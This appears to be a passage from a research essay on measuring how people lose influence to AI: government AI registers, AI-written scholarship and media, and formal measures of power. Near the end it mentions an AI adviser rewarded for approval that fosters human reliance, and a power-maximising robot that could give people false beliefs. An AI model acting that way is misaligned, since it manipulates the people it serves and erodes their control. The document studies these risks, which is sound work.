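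Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries, 86% of which were for systems used internally. The entries often included promises to reduce workloads or speed up service, but rarely an explanation of how staff learn to recognise the system's mistakes. The researchers studied the register rather than the offices, so their work is evidence of poor records but not of officials losing their discretion.

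Even a record that names a human decision-maker can mislead. The UK government says its records show that trained staff made the final decision in every case. According to Computer Weekly, Privacy International complained to the data protection regulator that "design nudges" in the Home Office tools encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Both claims could be true, because a caseworker can be recorded as making a decision after barely reviewing the recommendation.

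American agencies have a similar problem with the label "high-impact", which triggers extra safeguards. A use counts as high-impact only if AI is a "principal basis" for a decision or action. Agencies listed 110 uses that seemed high-impact but that they judged were not, often arguing that the AI was not the principal basis for the decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI played any part in the decision.

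### Governments as customers

The offices that keep these lists also promote AI. OMB's inventory follows a memorandum titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, and OMB's deputy director for management has cited the spread of chatbots as a success. More than three-quarters of the large federal agencies reported in 2025 that they had given at least 10,000 employees access to a chatbot. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat is responsible for the Directive, the register and a strategy that aims to put a "think AI" approach into all planning and funding requests, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026). Canadian departments use AI to work through benefit backlogs and streamline routine applications for passports and temporary visas.

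Combining the jobs has advantages, because officials who help departments adopt AI know where it is used, and a department may be more willing to talk to a colleague than to an inspector. But an office whose success depends on adoption has little reason to look hard for signs that adoption has gone too far. When American agencies had to meet minimum safeguards for their high-impact AI uses or end those uses, several changed their inventories at around the same time, and some removed the high-impact label. It is unclear from FedScoop's report whether they were correcting errors or avoiding the rules.

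Governments are also beginning to use AI in policymaking. Part of the US health department uses it to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's executive orders. The OMB deputy director has suggested using AI to check orders, memos and other policy documents for consistency with what the president wants. Ontario has a tool that helps policy teams find and analyse regulatory requirements. These uses could help an elected leader control a large bureaucracy, which would strengthen one form of human influence. They could also remove an informal check, since an official who reads a grant file might notice that an order has an unintended effect.

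Government registers contain little about AI used to research and draft policy. Britain's standard normally excludes analytical models that support broad policy-making, Canada's Directive excludes research and the drafting of documents, and American agencies can report "generating first drafts" of briefings as a single item for the whole agency. These exclusions save a lot of paperwork, but they mean that the public may be able to find out that AI sorts visa applications but not how much of the visa policy a minister signed came from AI.

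### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments may also refuse limits that suppliers try to place on their use of AI. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation in September by two votes to one.

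The majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The government has a democratic argument for its position. Voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's board, and a company that could restrict what an army does would hold a power nobody had elected it to exercise. Even so, the two disputed uses, autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, matter a great deal for gradual disempowerment because they would reduce the state's need for soldiers and police who can refuse an order.

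If a supplier should not set the limits, Congress and the courts must, and to do so they need to know what the military does with AI. The federal inventory will not help them, because it excludes the Defense Department. The government can reasonably keep details of individual weapons secret without withholding every total from every outsider. The Dutch justice ministries told the lower house of parliament that they keep internal records of algorithms too sensitive to publish. An auditor with security clearance could check such a list and report how it had changed.

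### Who discovered earlier failures?

Two scandals from the 2010s show that automated government decisions can harm people for years before anyone stops them. Both involved much simpler systems than today's AI.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the income people on benefits had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 over half the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would spread the A$13,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight on benefits. She would have to prove otherwise or repay money she did not owe. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

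The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay years of childcare benefits. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to choose which applications staff should check, and nationality was one of the factors. The model was only part of the cause, because officials and judges also read the law as requiring parents to repay everything over small mistakes, such as a missing signature.

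| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agencies | Lawyers warned in 2014 that the method would probably be unlawful | A lawyer advised in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly |
| Ombudsman | Criticised its fairness in 2017 but did not rule on its legality | Found in 2017 that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly |
| Courts and tribunals | A tribunal member rejected the method in 2017; the government conceded a court case in 2019 | The highest administrative court upheld the strict reading until 2019 |
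| Journalists and politicians | Publicised individual cases from late 2016 | Two newsrooms and several members of parliament exposed the scale from 2018 |

People inside both governments knew of serious problems early on, but their warnings did not stop the schemes. Outsiders forced the change, with much help from the victims and their lawyers. The outside bodies also had weaknesses. The agency did not appeal the Australian tribunal's rulings, so no higher court considered the method at that stage. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman. The Dutch court made the situation worse for years, and no audit office exposed either scheme.

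Registers might not have helped much. An American agency would not have had to list Robodebt, because averaging someone's income is not AI. Canada's Directive also excludes systems that only automate calculations. But a Dutch register entry might have revealed that the tax authority used nationality to select people for checks, which could have alerted a journalist or the data protection authority sooner.

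The victims in both countries also knew something was wrong, because they had received demands for money. Ombudsmen, courts and journalists depend on complaints like theirs, so they would struggle to notice an agency that made few mistakes but could no longer do its work without AI.

### Better records

Governments could require an entry before a system goes into use. Canada's Directive already requires this for impact assessments, and the rule would prevent delays like the IRS's two and a half years. A finance ministry could enforce it by refusing to pay for a system without an entry number. The rule would work best for large systems that a department buys or builds. It would not cover the websites that Ontario's civil servants visit, and entries would soon be out of date unless departments had to revise them.

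Counting decisions would give a better picture of delegation than counting systems. One department might have 40 AI tools that together settle 2,000 cases a year without a person, while another has a single tool that settles 900,000. A register of systems would make the first look forty times more automated. American agencies already have to report whether people can appeal against the result of a high-impact system, but OMB does not ask how many appealed or how many won.

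A department that decides on benefits or visas could publish the same counts that a statistics office could collect from companies about refunds, along with how many of its decisions were reversed on appeal or by a court.

When staff change fewer of an AI's recommendations, the AI may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. Suppose officers change 8% of recommendations in the AI's first year and 1% in its third. To find out why, an auditor could give 500 random cases from the third year to experienced officers who cannot see the AI's recommendations. If they disagree with the AI in about 5 cases, the AI has probably improved, but if they disagree in 40, the department's officers are probably approving decisions they would not have made themselves. Officers can also disagree with each other about hard cases, so the auditor would need to know how often they did so before the AI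 was introduced.

The number of successful appeals is a similarly weak measure. As long as the highest Dutch administrative court supported the tax authority, a low number of reversals would have looked reassuring. Someone outside the department has to be able to reopen cases, including those that nobody appealed.

These figures would cost money to collect, and setting a target could distort them. If ministers wanted to see more human involvement, staff might change trivial details just to record a correction. Collecting the figures would cost least for benefits, taxes and visas, where computers already record each step of a case. Policy decisions are fewer and less alike, so reviewing a sample of files would be more informative than a total count.

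### Could audit offices own the problem?

Most democracies have an independent audit office that examines how public bodies spend money and whether they follow the rules. These offices have already produced some of the best evidence about how governments use AI, so they are natural candidates to monitor the state's part in gradual disempowerment.

Government auditors can examine AI, but they are not required to track delegation over time. GAO studied the IRS because two members of Congress requested it. Auditors also need a standard to judge an agency against. GAO could check the IRS inventory against laws and official guidance, but no law sets out how many decisions people should keep or how quickly a department must be able to do without its AI. A legislature could solve part of this by requiring departments to publish how many decisions they hand to AI and the audit office to check the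 figures every year.

Audit offices can get more information than any other institution considered so far. GAO obtained an internal IRS inventory that listed more than twice as many AI uses as the IRS could make public, and Ontario's auditor saw records of which websites officials had opened. But audits can be slow. The IRS audit took almost two years, and the inventory it described was nine months old by the time GAO published it. Audit offices would also need staff who understand AI, and agencies are struggling to keep theirs. One IRS research group told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI.

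Audit offices usually cannot order a department to change anything. The IRS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations. The Ontario ministry accepted all five addressed to it, and the province's purchasing agency accepted four and part of another. Those responses suggest audits have influence, but a department can agree and then do little. Requiring ministers to answer each finding in parliament within a fixed period would meet the test of power. Parliament's own advisers could then help members judge whether the answers were adequate.

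Auditors answer to the legislature for the quality of their work, but under present rules officials could gradually lose the ability to decide cases themselves without the audit office having failed at its job. GAO found a similar gap at the IRS, where several bodies oversaw individual uses of AI but none was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. If the audit office had to report every year on delegation to AI, it would be accountable for noticing the trend, while ministers would remain accountable for the trend itself. This duty would cover only the public sector, because a government auditor normally has no right to inspect a bank's loan decisions or a newspaper's articles.

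## How much of what people read, watch and cite is made by AI?

National accounts and government registers contain little about culture, the third system over which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence. But most articles, songs and research papers are public, so researchers can look for signs of AI in them without permission from a company or ministry. They have found that AI helps to make a large and growing share of these works. Estimates for medical research alone range from under 3% to almost 90%, mostly because researchers counted different things.

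### Two ways to estimate the share

Some researchers judge each document separately. They train a classifier, usually called a detector, on examples of human and AI writing, use it to score new documents, and count those that score above a chosen threshold. This method identifies individual articles that an editor can check, but every detector wrongly flags some human work.

Others estimate the AI share of a whole collection without deciding which documents AI helped to write. They rely on marker words such as "delves", which AI models use much more than people do. Suppose a marker word appears in a fraction h of human abstracts and a fraction m of AI-assisted ones. If a share s of the abstracts are AI-assisted, the word should appear in this fraction of the whole collection:

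f = (1 − s) × h + s × m

Solving for s gives:

s = (f − h) ÷ (m − h)

If h is 1%, m is 11% and the word appears in 3% of abstracts, the AI share is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%.

The same formula can correct a detector's count, with h as the proportion of human documents the detector wrongly flags and m as the proportion of AI documents it catches. The detector company unslop (2026) set its threshold so that only 0.4% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed, would exceed it. The company reports that the detector catches 85% of AI academic text at that threshold. About a third of new papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, exceeded it. The formula raises that estimate to about 39%, provided the detector is equally good at catching text that AI only edited.

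Researchers can estimate h from papers written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Estimating m is harder because nobody has a large set of real papers known to be AI-assisted. Many researchers therefore make their own examples. For *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, reduce each of 7,200 abstracts from 2020 and 2021 to notes, then write a new abstract from the notes and a word count.

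A value of m obtained this way depends on the model and the prompt. If another prompt gave 6% instead of 11%, the same observed 3% would imply an AI share of 40%. In practice, two teams that studied the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated AI shares of 18% and 35%, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026).

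### From a lower bound to most biomedical papers

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used a method that doesn't require knowing m. They adapted the idea of excess deaths, which researchers used during the Covid pandemic to compare actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. An earlier version of the study, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), found that "delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 as its earlier trend predicted. Almost all the 2024 words were matters of style, whereas the many new words that came with the pandemic named new subjects, such as "remdesivir".

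The gap between actual and expected use, f − h, is a lower bound on the AI share, because m cannot exceed 100%. The bound can be far too low. In the example above, it would be 2%, when the true share is 20%. Kobak and colleagues studied more than 15 million biomedical abstracts and found that AI had processed at least 13.5% of those from 2024, and at least 40% in some groups.

*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.12 million papers from January 2020 to September 2024. It uses the other approach, with a value of m taken from AI-written text. AI use rose steadily, and fastest in computer science, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study. AI use was lower in mathematics and in the Nature journals, and higher among authors who posted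 papers often.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier excess-word study, have found a way to bring the lower bound close to the true share. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, 17 percentage points more than the expected 33%. AI could only add the word to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so at least 17 ÷ 67, or 25%, of all abstracts must have been AI-assisted. The researchers then counted papers that contained at least one word from a long list. Nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one, so this count gives a lower bound only slightly below the true share. In simulations where they knew the answer, the method was accurate to within two percentage points.

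One study of almost 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers estimated that 52% of those from 2024 were AI-assisted, rising to 89% by December 2025. A paper counts as AI-assisted even if AI only polished one paragraph, so AI didn't necessarily write 89% of the text. When measured by 255-word passages instead of whole papers, the December estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

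The share also varied by country in 2025, from 28% in the UK to 85% in South Korea. Many researchers use AI to write in a language that isn't their own. But Kobak and colleagues suggested that native speakers may also be better at noticing and removing words that AI overuses, so the British figure could be too low.

Most of the figures for 2026 come from detectors. *MELD* (2026) describes a detector that its developers ran on 5.7 million sections from 1.34 million arXiv papers. *SnapJudge* (2026) covers mathematical proofs, which ordinary detectors handle badly, and uses a very strict threshold, wrongly flagging only 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) examined summaries of projects funded by Japanese public research grants. The lowest estimate comes from *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated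 Text in Medical Literature* (2026), which classified 7,251 medical articles.

| Material | Period | AI share | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers (Holzwarth and colleagues) | December 2025 | 89% | Any sign of AI writing or editing |
| arXiv papers (unslop) | New papers, to July 2026 | About 33% | Full text above the threshold |
| arXiv papers (*MELD*) | January–July 2026 | 25.4% | Text flagged by the detector |
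| Japanese grant summaries | Fiscal year 2026 | 19.2% | Summary resembles AI-generated text |
| Proofs on arXiv (*SnapJudge*) | August 2026 | 17.6% | One sampled proof flagged as AI-generated |
| Medical articles | From January 2022 | 2.7% | Article contains AI-generated text |

The 2.7% and 89% figures are compatible. The lower one includes articles from before ChatGPT and comes from a detector of AI-generated text. A paper counts towards the higher one even if AI edited only a few of its sentences.

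The share of papers written with AI can also exceed the share of scientists who use it. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that scientists who began drafting with AI published 24% to 89% more papers, depending on their field and background. If half of all scientists used AI and each published 50% more papers as a result, they would produce 60% of all papers. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

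### What authors disclose

The share of mathematics papers posted to arXiv that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research (Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*).

In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) looked by hand for statements about AI use in all 152 papers posted in two branches of mathematics during one week in September. In 35% of the papers, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and in another 5% they reported using it only for tasks such as language editing or figures. In 4%, they stated that they had used no AI. The remaining 56% had no statement, so nobody can tell from these papers whether AI was involved.

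Elsewhere, disclosure is far below measured use. Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using language models (*LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*). Researchers at Peking University found only 76 disclosures of AI writing tools in more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, although 70% of the journals had rules on AI use. They estimated that one in 40 papers suspected of using such tools disclosed this, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026).

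Honest disclosure can still reveal uses of AI that a detector cannot. In a statement attached to an essay, the computer scientist William Kretschmer said he had used AI to find examples, check facts and help with the bibliography, but had written all the text himself. A perfect detector would find no AI writing in that essay, or in a proof that AI discovered and a mathematician wrote up without AI.

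Kretschmer (*On AI Disclosures*, 2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements about AI use. De Bie reports that Springer plans to make such statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of 2026. That will improve the data, but part of any rise in disclosed AI use in 2027 will come from the rule. Author lists can't replace these statements, because most publishers don't allow AI tools to be listed as authors (Computational Complexity, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026).

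### Newspapers, the web and video

AI was writing all or part of an estimated 9% or so of new articles in American newspapers by the summer of 2025. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 186,000 online articles from 1,500 newspapers to reach that figure. AI text was more common in small local papers and in articles about weather and technology. The 45,000 opinion pieces they examined from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* were 6.4 times as likely as the same papers' news articles to contain AI text, and prominent public figures had signed many of them.

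The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any use of AI, so readers could rarely have known about it.

Figures for the wider web and for video are rougher, and come largely from companies that sell services to people who make online content. The marketing company Graphite estimated in 2025 that AI generated about half of new articles on the web but about 14% of the articles in Google's search results. Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account that year and judged that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown were AI-generated. One new account is a tiny sample, but the test measured what YouTube showed a viewer rather than everything people had uploaded.

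### Why uploads are a poor guide to listening

Music has the best evidence on the difference between what AI produces and what people consume. The French streaming service Deezer, which uses its own detector, received nearly 75,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in April 2026, or 44% of new uploads, up from 60,000 and 39% in January (Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*). These tracks made up only 1–3% of streams, and Deezer judged about 85% of those streams to be fraudulent (Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*). Most of the fraud is probably bots playing tracks to collect royalties.

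Of every 10,000 streams on Deezer, 100 to 300 were of AI tracks, and only about 15 to 45 of these were genuine. AI tracks therefore made up almost half of uploads, but genuine listening to them accounted for less than half of one per cent of streams.

The upload figures also imply that AI's share grew between January and April because more AI tracks were added, while people uploaded about as much music as before. If 60,000 AI tracks a day were 39% of uploads in January, the other 61% came to about 94,000 a day. The same calculation for April gives about 95,000.

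Low demand explains part of the gap. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Luminate in which interest in AI music fell between May and November, as some people's views changed from positive to negative. But Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its figures partly reflect its own policy. If a service promoted these tracks, which cost little to make, people might listen to many more of them.

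AI's share of what people read can also be larger than its share of what is published. A local newspaper might use AI for only one article in twenty, but if that article is the weather forecast, it could be the one most people open. Estimates for scholarship have a similar gap, because they count a paper that nobody cites the same as one that a whole field relies on.

### How the estimates go wrong

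False positives matter most when AI use is rare. Suppose AI wrote 100 of 10,000 articles, and a detector catches 85% of AI text but wrongly flags 1% of human text. It will flag 85 AI articles and 99 human ones, so most of the flagged articles will have been written by humans. A stricter threshold would flag fewer human articles but miss more AI ones.

Human vocabulary also changes. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that people have started to use words that AI overuses in their own speech, and that some writers now deliberately avoid them. They don't know which effect is stronger. In the earlier example, if people's own use of the marker word rose from 1% to 2%, an analyst still using the 1% figure would estimate the AI share at 20% when it was actually 11%.

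New models may drop the words that identified older models' writing. Suppose the AI share doubles from 20% to 40% while m falls from 11% to 5%. The word then appears in 2.6% of abstracts, and an analyst who assumes that m is still 11% will wrongly report that the AI share fell to 16%. Detectors have the same weakness. MELD's scores levelled off or fell in some AI-related fields in 2026, and its developers think the style of the models may have changed rather than the amount of AI use.

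Even with a perfect method, researchers would have to decide what counts as AI-made. A Korean biologist may write a paper and have AI translate it, while a colleague gives AI a table of results and asks for a draft. Both papers would count as AI-assisted, although AI only translated the first. MELD's developers tried to distinguish editing from generation, but many documents involve both. It is also unclear how much AI affects ideas as well as wording. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that research was still following established trends.

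### Watermarks and provenance labels

A developer can make AI output easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect. In a simple version for text, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two equal groups at every step, and the model slightly favours one of them. Human writing uses the favoured group about half the time. If the model uses it 60% of the time, a 400-word passage will contain about 240 favoured words instead of 200. Only about one human passage in 30,000 would contain that many by chance. In a 25-word passage, the expected difference is only two or three words, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

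Provenance labels record where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers and AI companies developed together, a camera or AI program attaches a signed record of how it made or changed an image. Anyone with the right software can check whether somebody has altered the record.

Both methods could replace a statistical guess with a direct count, but only of content whose makers cooperate. Google reported in late 2025 that it had put its SynthID watermark on more than 20 billion items, but that figure can't be converted into a share without knowing the total amount of AI content. People who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave the watermark out, and rewriting a text can remove it. Taking a screenshot removes the signed record. When the *Washington Post* uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social media services in 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any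 indication that it was artificial.

Music services have not agreed on a system either. Apple Music asks artists and record companies to label AI songs, Qobuz detects and labels them itself, and Bandcamp bans them (techyes (2026)). In April, SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026) described Deezer as the only platform that both tagged AI music and published the numbers. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, which could lead to comparable figures but gives Deezer a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

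### Who could publish a regular series?

The US National Library of Medicine could start estimating how much scholarship is made by AI almost immediately. It runs PubMed Central, the archive that Holzwarth and colleagues used, and already releases the archive's open-access papers in bulk. It could publish an estimate every month with the staff of a small research group.

Measuring how much news, music and video is made by AI requires figures from private companies, so a media regulator is the best candidate for the job. Britain's Ofcom, for example, can demand information from broadcasters and many online platforms, and it already surveys where people get their news. National libraries could provide the texts, since publishers in many countries must give them a copy of what they publish.

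The regulator would need a random sample of full works with reliable dates. It should use the first published version of each work, as unslop did, so that a revision made in 2026 does not put AI text into the figures for 2023. It would also need data from platforms on how many times people opened or played each item, excluding bots. It could then publish the AI share of production and of consumption side by side.

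AI developers would have to supply tools to detect their watermarks and give analysts access to current models so that they could update m. To keep h up to date, the regulator could pay several hundred people each year to write articles under supervision without AI. It should also keep every sample so that analysts could run better detectors on the old works and correct the whole series, which they couldn't do with a survey whose question was badly chosen.

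Such a body should publish totals and keep its verdicts on individual works private. An error rate of 1% is tolerable in a national estimate, where analysts can correct for it, but a wrongly accused journalist could lose a job. A state agency that publicly declared which articles were written by humans would also gain influence over the press, which it doesn't need in order to track the trend.

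## Do such indicators measure influence, or only the use of AI?

Estimates of AI-written text, usage logs, government registers and the labour share record what AI does or what people earn, while gradual disempowerment concerns what people can still change. An editor who lets AI write half her newspaper but still decides what it prints has kept more influence than one who employs only human reporters but prints whatever his advertising software predicts will sell. An estimate of AI-written text, used as a measure of influence, would rank their newspapers the wrong way round. Statisticians call this a problem of validity, meaning that a measure may not capture what it is supposed to represent.

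### Influence as what would change

Influence is better defined counterfactually, as the extent to which an outcome would be different if people wanted something different. This definition only works for a named group and outcome, since voters together could always change an election even though one voter almost never does.

Suppose two council offices use the same AI to decide 1,000 housing applications a month. In office A, caseworkers read the files and overrule the system when they disagree, and their manager can rewrite its criteria in an afternoon. In office B, staff cannot overrule it, and only the supplier can change its settings. The council then votes to give priority to people leaving hospital, which should change 200 of the month's decisions.

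| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications the AI processes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Decisions staff overrule now | 60 | 0 |
| Decisions staff overrule once the AI makes fewer mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Decisions that change after the vote | 180 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

The two offices have identical usage figures. Counting overruled decisions distinguishes them at first, but not once the AI improves and the staff in office A find nothing to correct. Only the vote shows that the council has kept 90% of its influence over one office and 10% over the other.

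A council could run a drill instead of waiting for a real vote. It could invent a rule and give each office a week to redecide last month's closed cases under it. No applicant would be affected. Experienced officers from elsewhere would have to work out by hand which decisions should change, so the drill would take more work than reading a usage log.

### Does policy follow what citizens want?

Political scientists have tried to measure influence over a whole government. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied 1,779 proposed changes to US policy that national surveys had asked about between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among affluent people, who had higher incomes than 90% of the population. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the government made the change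 within four years.

Each group's support predicted policy when analyzed alone. In a statistical model that included all three groups, the coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, meaning their support made almost no difference to whether a policy was adopted. The coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. If the other groups were neutral, a proposal had an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it and a 45% chance when four in five did.

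Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because they often agreed with the affluent. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". A population looked after by a benevolent AI could likewise be satisfied with most decisions but unable to change any of them.

The finding depends on separating the influence of average citizens from that of the affluent, and the two groups mostly want the same things. Their support for proposals correlated at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, simulated data in which average citizens had just over half as much influence as the affluent. In more than 20% of his trials, Gilens and Page's method estimated that influence as essentially zero. He also found that when the two groups disagreed in the real data, each got its way about equally often. Gilens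 and Page published a response to his simulation.

Gilens's earlier work reached the same conclusion by looking only at proposals for which support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. In a newer criticism, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) argues that this choice can hide real influence, as the invented figures below illustrate.

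| Support among poor people | Adopted, where the rich are keener | Adopted, where the poor are keener | Adopted, all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | – | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | – | 40% | 40% |

In both middle columns, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. In the last column, which assumes equal numbers of each kind of proposal at 50% support, the same increase makes no difference, an example of Simpson's paradox. When Enns simulated a government that responded equally to rich and poor, Gilens's method almost exactly reproduced his original result, showing no influence for the poor and a great deal for the rich.

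Correcting this error doesn't show who has influence. Enns also simulated a government that responded only to the rich, and the corrected method still wrongly found that the poor had influence. He concludes that the groups' preferences are too similar for these data to separate. He also found that the 2014 model is sensitive to an assumption about survey error. The data do show that policy follows the preferences of the public as a whole at least as closely as those of business groups.

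In the blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) accepts much of this but doubts that it changes the political picture. He and Enns agree that the surveys cannot measure the influence of the very rich, because the "affluent" in the study had a household income of about $146,000. A reader of the post added that a proposal may need support from some very rich people before it reaches the political agenda and pollsters ask about it.

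The same difficulties would affect a test of whether governments were starting to follow AI companies instead of citizens. If the companies and the public agreed on most proposals, analysts could not tell whom the government was following. They would also have to wait until 2031 to know what became of proposals in a 2027 survey, and they would need to combine several years of proposals to get precise enough estimates. Gilens and Page's estimates have a standard error of 0.08. With only an average year's proposals, about 81, the standard error would be around 0.37, too large to distinguish even an estimate of 0.64 from zero.

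### Formal measures of power

Computer scientists have approached the question from the other end, by defining a person's power exactly and then asking how to calculate it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define it as the effective number of goals a person could achieve, whatever she happens to want. They designed the measure as an objective for AI systems to pursue. With the setting they recommend, it is:

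power = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

Each C is the chance that the person would achieve one possible goal if she tried, reduced if success would take a long time. Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable options, and the logarithm expresses the result in bits. Someone who could achieve any one of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of power. Someone with eight possible goals and an even chance of achieving each has 1 bit, because eight times 0.25 is 2, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1.

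Heitzig and Potham combine people's scores in a way that protects those with the least power. On one setting, if a person loses her last real choice, no gain for three others who started with the same power can make up for it. In an ordinary average, their gains could offset her loss.

The calculation needs a model of every state the world could be in, every possible goal, and how people would behave in pursuit of each. Even a world described by 30 yes-or-no facts has more than a billion possible states. Heitzig and Potham therefore analyse only toy situations, such as a robot that decides how many options to offer someone, and leave methods for larger models to later work. They also warn that their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. For example, a robot that maximised it might raise people's scores by giving them false beliefs about one another, if this helped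 them achieve their goals.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks how much a person can still guarantee for herself, whatever her AI adviser says. His example is a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, finds they are usually right and stops checking. A year later she can't work out the route alone, although she still wants to go to the same places. In his simplest model, someone who follows advice 70% of the time can guarantee only 30% of what she could achieve alone, because in the worst case all the advice would be bad.

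A person who relies on an AI adviser may be doing very well, and Oberman's index of loss credits the adviser for advice that helps. This distinguishes how well off people are from how much they could secure if the AI stopped serving them, and a measure of human influence needs to make the same distinction.

Oberman also proves that a single check when an AI adviser is introduced cannot limit the later loss, because using the adviser changes how much people rely on it. In one numerical example, an adviser rewarded for approval has no reason to encourage reliance in sessions of 15 exchanges, but has one in sessions of 16. Indicators therefore need regular updates, even for systems that passed a careful initial review.

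His model covers one person and one adviser. It leaves out changes in what the person wants, the decline of unused skills, and the possibility that advice helps her form a better plan of her own. Adding up millions of such relationships would still miss elections, markets and courts, through which people influence decisions together. But the idea of a guarantee suggests that an organisation could run a simple test by switching off its AI for a few days and seeing how much of the work it can still do.

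### What a democracy index can lend

Researchers who measure democracy also have to quantify something nobody can observe directly. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, uses 155 indicators to score 174 countries from 1975 to 2025. The scores, described in *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026), are based on two principles, popular control over public decisions and political equality. An index of human influence would have to measure something close to popular control.

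Some of the indicators are observations, such as voter turnout. Others are ratings, made either by experts surveyed about features that nobody can count or by researchers who score countries against written standards. One of these ratings covers how well a parliament can oversee the government. Experts could similarly rate whether a minister could overrule an AI system within a month, or whether a newspaper could still investigate a story without AI.

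Expert ratings could fall even if nothing had changed in the offices being rated, for example if alarming news about AI made the experts more pessimistic. Asking all the experts to rate the same few fictional offices each year would help detect this.

International IDEA publishes separate scores for representation, rights, the rule of law and participation, and declines to combine them. Suppose a country scores 0.9 for people's formal right to overrule AI and 0.3 for their practical ability to do so, while another scores 0.6 for both. Averaging the scores gives both countries 0.6. Multiplying them gives 0.27 and 0.36, which makes more sense if a right is worth little without the ability to use it. The choice of formula can decide whether the first country looks worse than the second. In *Agency for Sustainable Development*, a report for the UN Development Programme, Patil and Rovenskaya (2024)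 also advise against a single indicator of human agency. They note that people's ability to meet material needs is much easier to measure than their ability to affect society, so the easier part could dominate a combined score.

Almost all of International IDEA's scores come with estimates of uncertainty. An index of human influence would need them even more, because it would have to detect small changes over many years. For example, a fall from 0.62 to 0.58 might not reflect a real change if each score could be wrong by 0.05.

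An existing democracy index can't measure human influence on its own. Many of its indicators concern elections, rights and courts, which could all work normally while officials lost the ability to change what their AI systems did.

### Thresholds, gaming and what nobody counts

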